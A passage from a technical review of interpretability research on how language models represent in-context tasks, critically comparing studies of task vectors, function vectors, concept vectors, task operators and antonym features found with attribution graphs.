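The best evidence for constant shifts in a real model comes from *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which trained task vectors by gradient descent instead of extracting them from prompts. The trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven tasks when injected halfway through an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compared with 37–38% for extracted ones. The team then studied a task in which the model labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". They fitted one matrix that predicts, for every review, how the injected vector changes the final state. They used this matrix to build a new vector designed only to raise the scores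 of both labels, and at most layers it did about as well as the original.

In this task, the vector apparently makes both labels likely, and the model's own processing of the review determines which one it outputs. This explanation is plausible when there are only two possible answers. It is less clear that it would be enough for tasks with many possible answers, such as antonyms or capitals, and the team did not run the same analysis on those.

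Yang and colleagues also found that vectors trained for late layers work there, though less well. This weakens the argument that later layers have to combine extracted vectors with the operand, which was based on extracted vectors failing in late layers. They found that layers after an early injection mostly rotate the vector towards the directions of the answer words. A rotation that is the same for every input is linear, so an extracted vector could fail in late layers because it still points the wrong way.

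Trained vectors can also combine two transformations, which the experiments on lists did not test. Adding a vector for translating English into French and one for changing masculine words to feminine made the model turn words like "actor" into words like "actrice" more accurately than a prompt with examples did.

### The rank-one limit

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues derive a limit on what an injected vector can express. They conjecture that the vector acts like a single prompt example formed by mixing the original ones.

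Their proofs concern a much simpler setting than a language model. The inputs x are random vectors, the outputs are y = Wx for a random matrix W, and the transformer has linear attention (no softmax) and no MLPs. The proofs also restrict the form of its weights. Given n examples, the best single layer of this kind predicts

ŷ = W′x, where W′ is proportional to y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

Each term measures how similar the query x is to one example input and returns that example's output, scaled by the similarity. A single term is a matrix of rank one, which means that all its outputs lie on one line. Ten examples can give a matrix of rank ten. If the task vector replaces them all with one mixed example (x̄, ȳ), only one term is left:

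ŷ is proportional to ȳ (x̄ · x)

The query can change the size and sign of the prediction but not its direction.

A task that includes its own inverse should therefore fail. If a rank-one matrix maps x to y and y back to x, both must lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice returns x, so c² = 1, and the only possible mappings are copying (y = x) and negation (y = −x).

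The team tested this in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by mixing both directions of a task in one prompt, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The table shows accuracy when the prompt contains ten examples and when a task vector replaces them.

| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse direction | Vector, both directions | Examples, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
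| Verb and gerund | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Present and past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Copying | – | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The failure is clearest for converting between upper and lower case, where the vector works almost perfectly in either direction alone but performs close to chance when the two are mixed. The vector does well on copying and antonyms, which the team identifies with the two permitted cases, y = x and y = −x.

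Taken literally, though, the limit also rules out tasks that the vectors perform. If all outputs lie on one line, a rank-one map cannot turn 26 letters into 26 different capitals, or even copy them. Something outside the theorem must therefore supply the letter, most likely the query's own state in the residual stream. The vector then only has to supply "upper case", which a constant shift can do. By the inequality above, a constant shift would also fail on the two-way task, unless the unaided model preferred switching case to repeating the letter. The team saw vectors lead to the right letter in the wrong case, which fits this explanation as well as theirs. The experiment is good evidence that extracted vectors cannot handle swaps, but it only weakly supports rank as the reason.

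The limit also doesn't apply to added vectors in general. The four-unit network could easily learn to switch case, with one unit that raises "A" when "a" and the task are present, and another that raises "a" when "A" and the task are present. The theorem excludes this solution because it assumes a transformer without MLPs.

The idea that a task vector is equivalent to one example also holds only loosely. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama, a task vector reaches 69% on factual tasks, about the same as one real example, but 85% on linguistic tasks, where one real example reaches 56%. The conference version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* refers to "representative" demonstrations, which fits these results better, since a distilled example could well be more useful than a random one. If each vector counts as another example, injecting several into a prompt with several examples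 should help with two-way tasks. It does, but only by one or two percentage points over injecting one.

*One Task Vector is not Enough*, by Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, tested Llama 3 8B on a much larger set of 3,096 tasks. It likewise found that success varied greatly by type of task, and that complex tasks relied on several vectors.

### Letting the intervention depend on the input

An alternative is to replay more of what the examples do to the model. Xiong and colleagues start from an exact property of attention. A head's output is a weighted average over tokens, so it splits into a part from the examples and a part from everything else:

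u = r u′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would write if it could not attend to the examples, r is the share of its attention on other tokens, and b is the contribution from the examples. A head that puts 70% of its attention on the examples has r = 0.3.

For a single prompt, this only rewrites the head's output. The empirical claim is that r and b vary so little between queries on the same task that their averages can replace the examples. The team records r and b at every layer and token position, averages them over 32 prompts, and applies the averages, which they call a task operator, to prompts without examples. The change at each head is (r − 1)u′ + b, which depends on the query through u′.

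They compared task operators with vectors on four models and eight tasks. These are the results, in percent, for six of the tasks on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. "Deduplicate" means removing repeated items, and the last two rows are sets of math problems.

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
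| Upper case | 0.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Deduplicate | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| MATH500 | 19.0 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 61.2 |

Task operators improve on vectors by a large margin, but their dependence on the input explains only some of the improvement. They also act at many more positions than the vectors do. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the full operator scores 39.1% on reversing. When it is restricted to the fixed words of the prompt template, it still depends on the input but scores only 7.8%. The same restriction does not lower the score on translation, so the operator's advantage over vectors on that task does not come from acting on the query's own words or on the output.

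The team also tried r and b separately. With either one alone, accuracy on translation and upper case fell to zero. They conclude that an additive term is insufficient by itself, but ordinary function vectors, which are purely additive, reach 94.5% on upper case in the same model. Adding b at every layer without rescaling probably disrupts the model, since it cuts accuracy on GSM8K to 34.9%, from 74.5% with no intervention.

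### How the examples add up to a vector

If the vector does not contain the operand, the examples in the prompt should determine most of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured what each example contributes, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to example i and the query, and recorded the resulting function vector vᵢ. They then approximated the vector from the full prompt as a weighted sum:

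v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depend on an example's position but are the same for every prompt in a batch. The weighted sum still points in nearly the same direction as the real vector (an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925) and accounts for at least 87.5% of its variance. Injecting the sum also recovers most of the real vector's effect on accuracy. Some of this agreement is expected, because attention heads compute weighted sums.

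More informative examples count more. "Cut → cut" could demonstrate either the past tense or simple copying, whereas "go → went" rules out copying. The team's prompts had two ambiguous examples for every clear one. For the past tense with ten examples, the clear ones received 32% of the attention on examples when examples could not attend to one another, and 61% when they could. Replacing the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones removed the preference for clear examples.

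Reading earlier examples could improve the vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing what they copy. Wang and colleagues switched the two effects on and off separately and found that changes in attention helped more, and more consistently.

These results fit poorly with the linear-attention theory behind the rank-one limit, in which an example counts for more the closer its input is to the query. In Gemma, an example counts for more when it makes the task clearer. Corrupting the query mostly reduced the total attention on examples, while corrupting the examples changed which ones the heads attended to most. Tasks involving capital letters were an exception, because their queries help show what the task is.

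### Task vectors in small trained transformers

Experimenters can check how task and operand combine in small transformers because they know exactly which tasks the training data contains. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a small model trained on linear regression has a mean squared error of about 0.25 with the task vector, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions.

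Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained models on rolls of biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends on the current one according to a table of probabilities, and here each task has its own table. After a long context, the hidden state in most layers is close to

average state + task vector + vector for the current token

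The team measured how much of the variation this sum misses because task and token interact. For dice, the interaction never exceeds 1.3% of the variation due to task and token. For Markov chains, it stays below 2% in the first three layers, then rises to 12.5%, 42.0% and 51.2% in the last three. This difference makes sense because the next roll of a die does not depend on the last one, whereas the next symbol in a Markov chain depends on both the table and the current symbol. The model keeps operand and task as separate terms at first and combines them late, much as the four-unit network does.

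When the context is too short to identify the task, the state contains a mixture of task vectors. Each task's weight in the mixture roughly tracks its Bayesian probability given the evidence so far. Replacing the mixture with a random one moved the model's predictions towards those that the new weights imply.

If the training data is diverse enough, the model handles tasks that were absent from training with a different set of directions, almost at right angles to the task vectors. For Markov chains, removing the task-vector directions eliminated all of the benefit of context on the main training tasks but only 13% of it on new tasks. Removing the other directions eliminated 2% of the benefit on the main training tasks and nearly 100% on new ones. A vector extracted for a familiar task may therefore be a poor guide to how a model learns an unfamiliar one.

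The sum breaks down on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing point can depend on a bracket far back in the text and no short summary of the context is enough. Yan and colleagues find a similar geometry for word tasks in pretrained language models, with one exception among the 12 they examined, but they did not test it by intervening on those models. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did intervene on Llama 3 8B in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They corrupted the examples in a prompt, then restored only 68 to 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, which recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Restoring all the other dimensions instead recovered none of it.

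## Does the vector hold the operation, the likely answers or the prompt's format?

A vector that makes a model give antonyms could hold a list of likely answers, raising the scores of "sweet", "young" and other common adjectives whatever the query. It could hold the format of the prompts it came from, such as one English word after "A:". Or it could hold the operation itself, in a form that works on any word in any prompt. It could also hold all three, so the useful experiments are those in which they lead to different outputs.

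### Rebuilding a vector from its top words

Todd and colleagues tested whether their vectors hold only a list of likely words by trying to rebuild them from words alone. Decoding the plural vector directly into tokens gives plural nouns ("cards", "stocks", "helmets"), and the past-tense vector gives past-tense verbs. The antonym vector gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which look more like words about opposition than like answers. The French vector gives nonsense. If a vector held only such a list, a replacement built from the list would work equally well.

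"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" took the 100 most probable tokens for each vector and searched for a new vector that decodes to those tokens with the same relative probabilities. It repeated the search with all of GPT-J's roughly 50,000 tokens. The table shows zero-shot accuracy after injecting each version.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
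|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

On four of the six tasks, the 100-token version does about as well as no vector at all. It does best on capitals, which fits the earlier suspicion that this vector partly just boosts capital cities. (That figure is noisy, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points across runs.)

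In the last column, the rebuilt French and antonym vectors recover most of the original effect. This is little evidence that a list of answers is enough, because a vector rebuilt from every token is close to a copy of the original. GPT-J's residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the 50,000 token scores determine nearly everything about a vector except its length.

Another limit of the reconstruction test is that it decodes the vector as if it sat at the end of the model, whereas the team injects it much earlier. Later layers rotate Yang and colleagues' trained vectors towards the answer words, which shows that a vector can favour certain answers without decoding to them directly. The test therefore rules out only a short list of words encoded in the form the final layer uses.

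### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for the answer inside the model as well as inside the vector. The study covers 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, namely the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. Nadaf calls the vectors function vectors, but they are differences between whole hidden states:

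v = average state after 15 correct examples − average state after 15 incorrect examples

Nadaf looked for answers with the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to the residual stream at an earlier layer and lists the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. An answer counts as readable if it is among the top ten tokens for more than 10% of queries at some layer. Steering counts as successful if its accuracy exceeds 10%. The two criteria divide the 72 combinations of task and model into four cells.

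| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

The abstract calls steering without decodability "universal" because steering scores higher than the lens for every task on every model. But steering works while the lens fails in only 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In three others, the lens works and steering fails, which is hard to reconcile even with the weaker claim that steering always scores higher. The thresholds are also looser than they sound. Average steering accuracy is below 10% in ten combinations, but the table lists only four as failures, presumably because it uses each task's best template.

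A bigger problem is that the lens readings come from runs without the vector. In that condition, the base Llama model gives the right capital 8% of the time, and the lens finds the capital among the top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time. Adding the vector raises the model's accuracy to 88% at best. There is no reason to expect the lens to find a capital when the model isn't about to output one, so the gap between 5.6% and 88% mainly shows that the vector helps.

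Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs, which is a more relevant test. For capitals in the same Llama model, readability never rises above 7.8%. This seems strange, because at the last layer the lens shows the model's next-token prediction. The difference in scoring probably explains it. Steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens result covers only the first, so a continuation such as "the city of Paris" would count as a success for steering and a failure for the lens. Three of the ten cells come from the task of giving a word's first letter, where a match within three generated tokens can easily happen by chance.

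In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, by contrast, injecting the vector for an object's colour raises readability from 1.2% to 91.8% with one template. Nadaf suggests that vectors write the answer into the residual stream in Mistral but redirect attention or MLPs in Llama and Gemma. The scoring mismatch makes this comparison between model families uncertain.

Nadaf's vectors mostly decode to fragments such as "deo" and "oman", even when they steer with over 90% accuracy. Nadaf concludes that they hold instructions rather than answers. That may be right, but the vectors work best at layers 2 to 8, where the final readout is least likely to produce meaningful tokens, whatever the vectors hold. The subtraction also matters, because if the incorrect examples pair the wrong queries with answers of the right kind, subtracting them removes any information about likely answers. Todd's vectors involve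 no subtraction, and several of them decode to sensible answers.

### The same relation in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested how much of the prompt's format a vector keeps by changing the format while keeping the relation the same. They used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category ("apple → fruit"), cause and effect ("rain → wet"), translation, past tense and plural. They presented each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English, which the model answers with a letter. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5.

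The function vectors were built in the usual way, from heads chosen by their average indirect effect across all three formats. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the vectors cluster by format rather than by relation. Vectors from prompts of the same format have an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), even when the relations differ. An antonym vector from open-ended prompts is nearly at right angles to one from multiple-choice prompts, though the two should point the same way if they held only the relation.

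The clusters remain when the multiple-choice prompts ask for a word, so they don't only reflect the difference between answering with a letter and answering with a word. The relation is also present within each format. The team took the three heads that rank in the top ten for every format and compared their outputs on multiple-choice prompts alone. These outputs group by relation. Across formats, the outputs for the same relation are again nearly orthogonal. So a function vector seems to hold something like "antonym in multiple-choice format".

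### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that represent a relation in the same way everywhere. For each head, they computed the similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They compared these similarities with an ideal table that has a 1 wherever two prompts share a relation and a 0 elsewhere:

head's score = rank correlation between actual similarities and ideal table

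A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. These are different heads from the function-vector heads, though they are in roughly the same layers. In all four models, the top five heads on each score do not overlap, and the top 20 have at most four in common. The separation is weaker further down the rankings. In the smaller Qwen model, the two top-100 lists share 39 heads.

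Concept vectors cluster by relation across prompt formats, though they keep some trace of the format. They cluster this way partly because the researchers chose the heads for this property, so steering is a more independent test.

The steering prompts contain three examples of one relation and two of translation into French, followed by a query. Without steering, the model tends to translate. After "salty", the larger Llama assigns a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The team then injected antonym vectors extracted from each of the three formats. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

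| | From English prompts | From French prompts | From multiple-choice prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet" +56 | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | opening bracket +53 |
| Concept vector | "sweet" +49 | "sweet" +54 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", so the French function vector produces a correct antonym in the wrong language. The multiple-choice vector makes the model start an answer like "(a)", which doesn't answer the query. This is a single query, but the pattern holds on average. In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts substantially raise the probability of French words, while concept vectors barely raise it. Across models, concept vectors from different prompt formats also produce more similar output distributions than function vectors do.

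Although concept vectors are more stable, function vectors generally give larger gains when the extraction format matches the prompt. Concept vectors have almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, where nothing else indicates the task. They seem able to strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrates, but not to introduce one. Both kinds of vector had to be amplified to 10 or 15 times their natural strength.

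It is unclear whether models use concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues repeated the head-patching experiment across formats, copying head outputs from one format into corrupted prompts of another. Function-vector heads again ranked highest, and no concept-vector head reached the top five for any pair of formats. The researchers suggest that concept-vector heads may detect the relation while function-vector heads act on it, or that concept-vector heads may belong to a backup mechanism that models don't need for ordinary prompts.

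Some relations may have no format-independent vector. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of Llama 3.1, looked for vectors for "previous" and "next" using familiar lists (Monday → Tuesday) and puzzles in which the model must pick the letter or word before or after a marker. The vectors grouped by type of list or by format, and those for "next" had nothing in common across the groups.

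### Why rewording seems harmless

Nadaf's results on transfer appear to contradict all this. Each task has eight templates, and Nadaf extracted a vector with one template and injected it into the others, for 4,032 pairs. In the base Llama model, the antonym vector scores 73.8% with its own template and 74.4% with the others. The same comparison gives 84.5% and 88.7% for plurals, 89.3% and 79.3% for past tenses, and 83.3% and 65.6% for translation into Spanish, the worst case. Vectors transfer as well between styles of wording as within them, and Nadaf infers that a vector captures an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on the form of the prompt.

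The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the outcome.

| | Nadaf | Opiełka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Hidden state after correct examples minus hidden state after incorrect ones | Sum of a few heads' outputs, with nothing subtracted |
| What varies | Wording, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =" | Language, and open-ended or multiple-choice questions |
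| Does the test prompt indicate the task? | Yes, every template names or describes it | Partly, through three examples mixed with two of another task |
| Answer expected | The same word with every template | A word, a foreign word or a letter, depending on format |

The subtraction alone could explain much of the difference. Nadaf's correct and incorrect examples use the same template, so the subtraction largely cancels whatever the hidden state contains about the template, while Opiełka and colleagues leave that information in.

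Nadaf's formats are also much more similar to each other. All eight templates require the same answer in the same language, so a vector that promotes "sweet" after "salty" will succeed with any of them. Multiple choice requires a different kind of answer and extra steps, such as comparing the options.

The prompt "The opposite of salty is" already specifies the task, and the base Llama model answers 46% of such queries correctly with no examples and no vector. The vector may only need to make the model follow the instruction more reliably. A vector that just made the model answer the question immediately would also transfer between templates, and the transfer tests cannot distinguish it from an antonym vector because they stay within a task. Injecting the plural vector into "The opposite of X is" would help settle this. Nadaf also reports the best accuracy over all layers and several strengths,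 which makes the tests more likely to show successful transfer.

Todd and colleagues found an intermediate result when they injected their vectors into prompts with 20 other templates, which changed the labels and separators around the query. Average zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J was 40.0%, compared with 57.5% for the original template and 6.2% with no vector. Head-based vectors can therefore also work after a change of wording, even with nothing subtracted from them, though accuracy drops noticeably.

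The similarity between two vectors is a poor guide to whether they transfer between templates, so near-orthogonal vectors may still transfer. In Nadaf's data, the task alone explains 40–59% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and adding the vectors' cosine similarity explains at most another 1.1 percentage points. The vectors for spelling a word backwards are among the most alike across templates, yet they hardly work with any template. How well a vector works with its own template predicts transfer much better, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93.

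Opiełka and colleagues' patching experiment supports the same conclusion. Copying a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts raises the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, although the two formats' function vectors are nearly orthogonal. So vectors that look unrelated can still trigger the same operation, but the effect is much weaker in the other direction, where the largest gain is 0.02.

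### Negation

Most of the tasks so far are simple mappings between words. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, studied a harder task, negation. Understanding "I do not call customer service often" requires finding the word that negates (the cue) and working out which other words it affects (the scope). They extracted function vectors and task vectors for finding the cue and for finding the scope from GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, using sentences from online reviews. They tested the vectors on new sentences that the model already solves with ten examples, so a failure would mean that the vector doesn't restore an ability the model has when given examples.

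By that standard, the vectors work for finding the cue but mostly fail for finding the scope. The best vectors score about 90% on cues in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen. Their scores on scope range from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the form of the answer.

The success is less impressive than it looks, because the sentences contain only three possible cues, "not", "no" and "n't", and a vector that simply boosts those words could do well. Boosting a fixed set of words wouldn't work for scope, because the answer comes from the sentence itself. Vectors may have failed on scope because most answers are several words long, but they still did poorly when the team asked for only the last word. Whatever the cause, a vector that boosts likely answers would produce this pattern of results.

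### Changing the language

Changing the language is another way to separate an operation from its surface form. A function vector from French prompts might hold French itself or something more general, such as "reply in the foreign language". Opiełka and colleagues extracted vectors from Spanish prompts and injected them into prompts whose translation examples were in French. These vectors boosted French words almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, which would be unexpected if they held Spanish itself.

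The team also reversed the languages for concept vectors. They mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English, then injected antonym concept vectors extracted from English prompts. The model moved towards Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" for "vivo", whereas a vector specific to English antonyms should have produced English words.

In both experiments, the vector carries part of the task and the prompt supplies the language. The results are good evidence that the vectors hold something more general than words of one language, but they don't show that a vector could make a model translate into a language that appears nowhere in the prompt.

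### Relations between objects in pictures

If several operations share the same possible answers, a vector that held only a list of those answers could not explain how a model picks the right one. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) set up such a test in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, using OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, two models that read both images and text. Each synthetic picture has a reference object near the centre, one object on each of its four sides and a sixth object elsewhere. Given the reference object's name, the model must name the object above it, below it, to its left or to its right. The same picture can be used for all four relations.

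The team treats any improvement over zero-shot accuracy as evidence that a vector encodes the relation, which is a weak test. On pictures of ten objects absent from the extraction data, extracted vectors score 11% in OpenFlamingo and 23.3% in Qwen3-VL. Picking one of the five other objects at random would give 20%.

They then fine-tuned the vectors on 1,000 other pictures while leaving the models' weights unchanged. On the new objects, accuracy rose to only 13.6% in OpenFlamingo but to 72.2% in Qwen3-VL. A prompt with four examples reaches 21.3% in Qwen3-VL. A stored list of answers would not easily explain the Qwen3-VL result, since the training pictures did not contain these objects. The result shows that one fixed vector can make the model select by position, though that vector is mostly a product of the extra training.

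Even here, a vector could succeed without using the operand, the reference object, because that object is always near the centre and "above it" nearly always means "at the top of the picture". The team also reports gains from fine-tuning on real photographs, which lack this fixed layout.

They also combined the four vectors to handle relations such as "above and to the left", weighting each vector according to how much it helped the model name the right object in a single example. The combined vector scores 45.1% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 28.7% for a prompt with four examples. A stricter test would compare it with the "above" vector alone, which might often find the same object.

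### Moving an operation from numbers to letters

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) reports the strictest test. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Shan tests whether the difference between two operations, measured in one set of symbols, has the right effect in another. The symbols are the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p and the 16 four-digit binary strings. The operations are successor, predecessor and reflection (15 − x), with the first two wrapping round at the ends.

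For each number x, Shan takes the difference between the model's hidden states when it is asked for the predecessor and for the successor. The difference is then added to the state for a letter five places further along:

difference(x) = state(predecessor of number x) − state(successor of number x)

new state = state(successor of letter x + 5) + difference(x)

For x = 3, the letter is "i" (counting from a = 0). The model would normally answer "j", and the added difference should push it towards "h". The shift of five places ensures that carrying over the source answer would not have the same effect. That answer is 2, the predecessor of 3, and it would push the model towards "c".

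Shan set the criteria for failure before looking at the confirmation data and kept them in a private record rather than a public registry. Each of the 36 candidates combined a wording, a pair of symbol sets and a change of operation. To pass, a candidate had to beat both random vectors of the same length and differences taken from the wrong operations. It had to do so in both directions between the two symbol sets, after correction for the number of candidates tested, and to pass in two separate rounds.

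Of the 36 candidates, only the change from successor to predecessor between numbers and letters, in one of two wordings, passed both rounds. Most of the others never reached the causal test because the model wasn't accurate enough on the underlying task, so they can't be counted as failures to transfer. In the confirmation round, six candidates qualified and three passed, including two that had not passed the first round. Shan later repeated the successful test with different software and got identical figures, which checks the code but adds no new data.

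For the successful candidate, the added difference moved the model 55% of the way from the successor answer to the predecessor answer. Random vectors moved it about 3%. Differences from the wrong operations moved it 29%, so about half the effect is not specific to the operation. Part of this nonspecific effect may come from pushing the model away from "successor", which raises "h" (the predecessor answer) relative to "j" (the successor answer) whichever operation replaces it.

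The result also doesn't show that a single vector encodes "predecessor". Shan computes a new difference for every number, so each difference may contain information about its own operand. The experiment doesn't test whether a single average difference would work for all 16.

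## Do sparse dictionaries find operations as single features?

To extract a function vector, a researcher chooses a task, writes examples of it and averages over them. The resulting vector may correspond to a unit that the model uses, or it may combine whatever the prompts had in common. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders offer a check on this because they learn their features from ordinary text, without a list of tasks. If one of these dictionaries contains an antonym feature, it is not there because a researcher chose antonyms as a task.

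A feature that encodes an operation could still go unnoticed because its label describes a property. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that labels based on activating text describe only the contexts where a feature activates.

### The antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced each answer with an attribution graph, which is a diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly active features, and its edges show how much one feature contributes to another. They then grouped related features by hand.

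The feature groups represent an operation, an operand and a language. Antonym features appear at the last token in the middle layers. In other text, they fire just before the model gives the opposite of a recent adjective. Early features on the word "small" capture its sense of size, and features at the last token in the first few layers track the language. The antonym features lead to "say large" features, and the language features help determine the language of the answer.

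The team edited each part separately.

| Part edited | Where its features are | What replaces them | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early layers, on "small", "petit" or "小" | Features for heat from an English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
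| Language | First few layers, last token | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two edits use features from English prompts but produce French answers to French prompts and Chinese answers to Chinese prompts, so those features can't simply be boosting English words.

To swap the operation, the team set the synonym features to six times their activation in the original synonym prompt. The swap only began to work at about four times the original activation, in all three languages, so the experiment does not show that these features would determine the answer at their natural strength. Perhaps the group contains only part of what normally makes the model give a synonym.

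It also doesn't test the synonym features on a different word. They came from a prompt about "small", and the team put them into other prompts about "small", so features that favoured words for little things in any language would have passed this test. Putting them into a prompt about "hot" would show whether they stand for "synonym" in general. The evidence for the antonym features is better, because the operand edit leaves them in place and the model gives the opposite of the new word.

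The three prompts share many features but not all. Of the 27 features in the groups that the team calls multilingual, 20 are active on all three prompts. Only 10 appear in all three graphs after pruning, which removes features that contribute little to the answer. A feature can thus be active in every language but matter in only one or two. (The 27 come from groups already identified as multilingual, so 20 out of 27 would be a generous estimate for the circuit as a whole.)

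Lindsey and colleagues say that the synonym and antonym features can be understood as function vectors. The features appear where function vectors would be expected, since Todd and colleagues also extract their vectors at the last token and inject them in the early and middle layers. But the comparison is an analogy, because Lindsey's team didn't extract function vectors from Claude and check whether they point in the same directions as the features.

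The synonym and antonym features are also less opposed than their names suggest. The dot product of a synonym feature's encoder direction with an antonym feature's is always positive, so both kinds tend to respond to similar states. The lowest dot product between their decoder directions is only slightly below zero. Subtracting the antonym features is therefore not the same as adding the synonym features, and the team had to do both.

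### What attribution graphs leave out

The antonym features seem to affect the answer mainly by changing where attention heads look, which attribution graphs cannot show. The graphs hold attention patterns fixed as they were on the original prompt, along with the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. This makes the contribution of a feature s to a later feature t a simple product:

contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

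The contributions then add up exactly to the input of t, but the graph leaves out any effect that s has by redirecting attention. The same is true of the transcoder circuits in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

For antonyms, the method leaves out how the operation and the operand interact. One way a fixed vector could give a different answer for each operand is by redirecting an attention head towards that operand, in this case "small". Lindsey and colleagues regard this gap as something of a counterexample to their method.

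In other cases the gap makes a graph nearly useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph shows features for "Sally" promoting the answer "Sally", but not why the model attended to that name. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it does not show how the model picked out 1945.

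The transcoder is also an imperfect copy of the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding the easiest ones, where the original was more than 80% confident. When they study a single prompt, they correct the difference by adding error nodes, which have no interpretation. Error nodes can make up the whole explanation. In a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes.

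Even with these corrections, the copy may reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. When the team disturbed the copy and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew in later layers. Interventions on the original model are therefore essential, but some of their apparent successes are automatic, because the method fixes the features before a chosen layer at their edited values and effects up to that layer must then agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, and the antonym edits do well by that standard.

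Only about a quarter of the prompts gave satisfying graphs, so the team calls the antonym circuit an existence proof. It shows that a model can organise an operation this way, but gives little idea of how often this happens.

Finally, the graphs seldom show whether an operation is a single feature. Dictionaries often split a concept into several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. The number of antonym features therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary, and the person who groups them decides whether to call them one unit.

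### Antonyms in open models

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the antonym study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own MLP neurons instead of a dictionary. They had found that circuits of neurons can be as small and accurate as circuits of autoencoder features. They used 54 prompts to test the model on the opposites of six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in nine languages.

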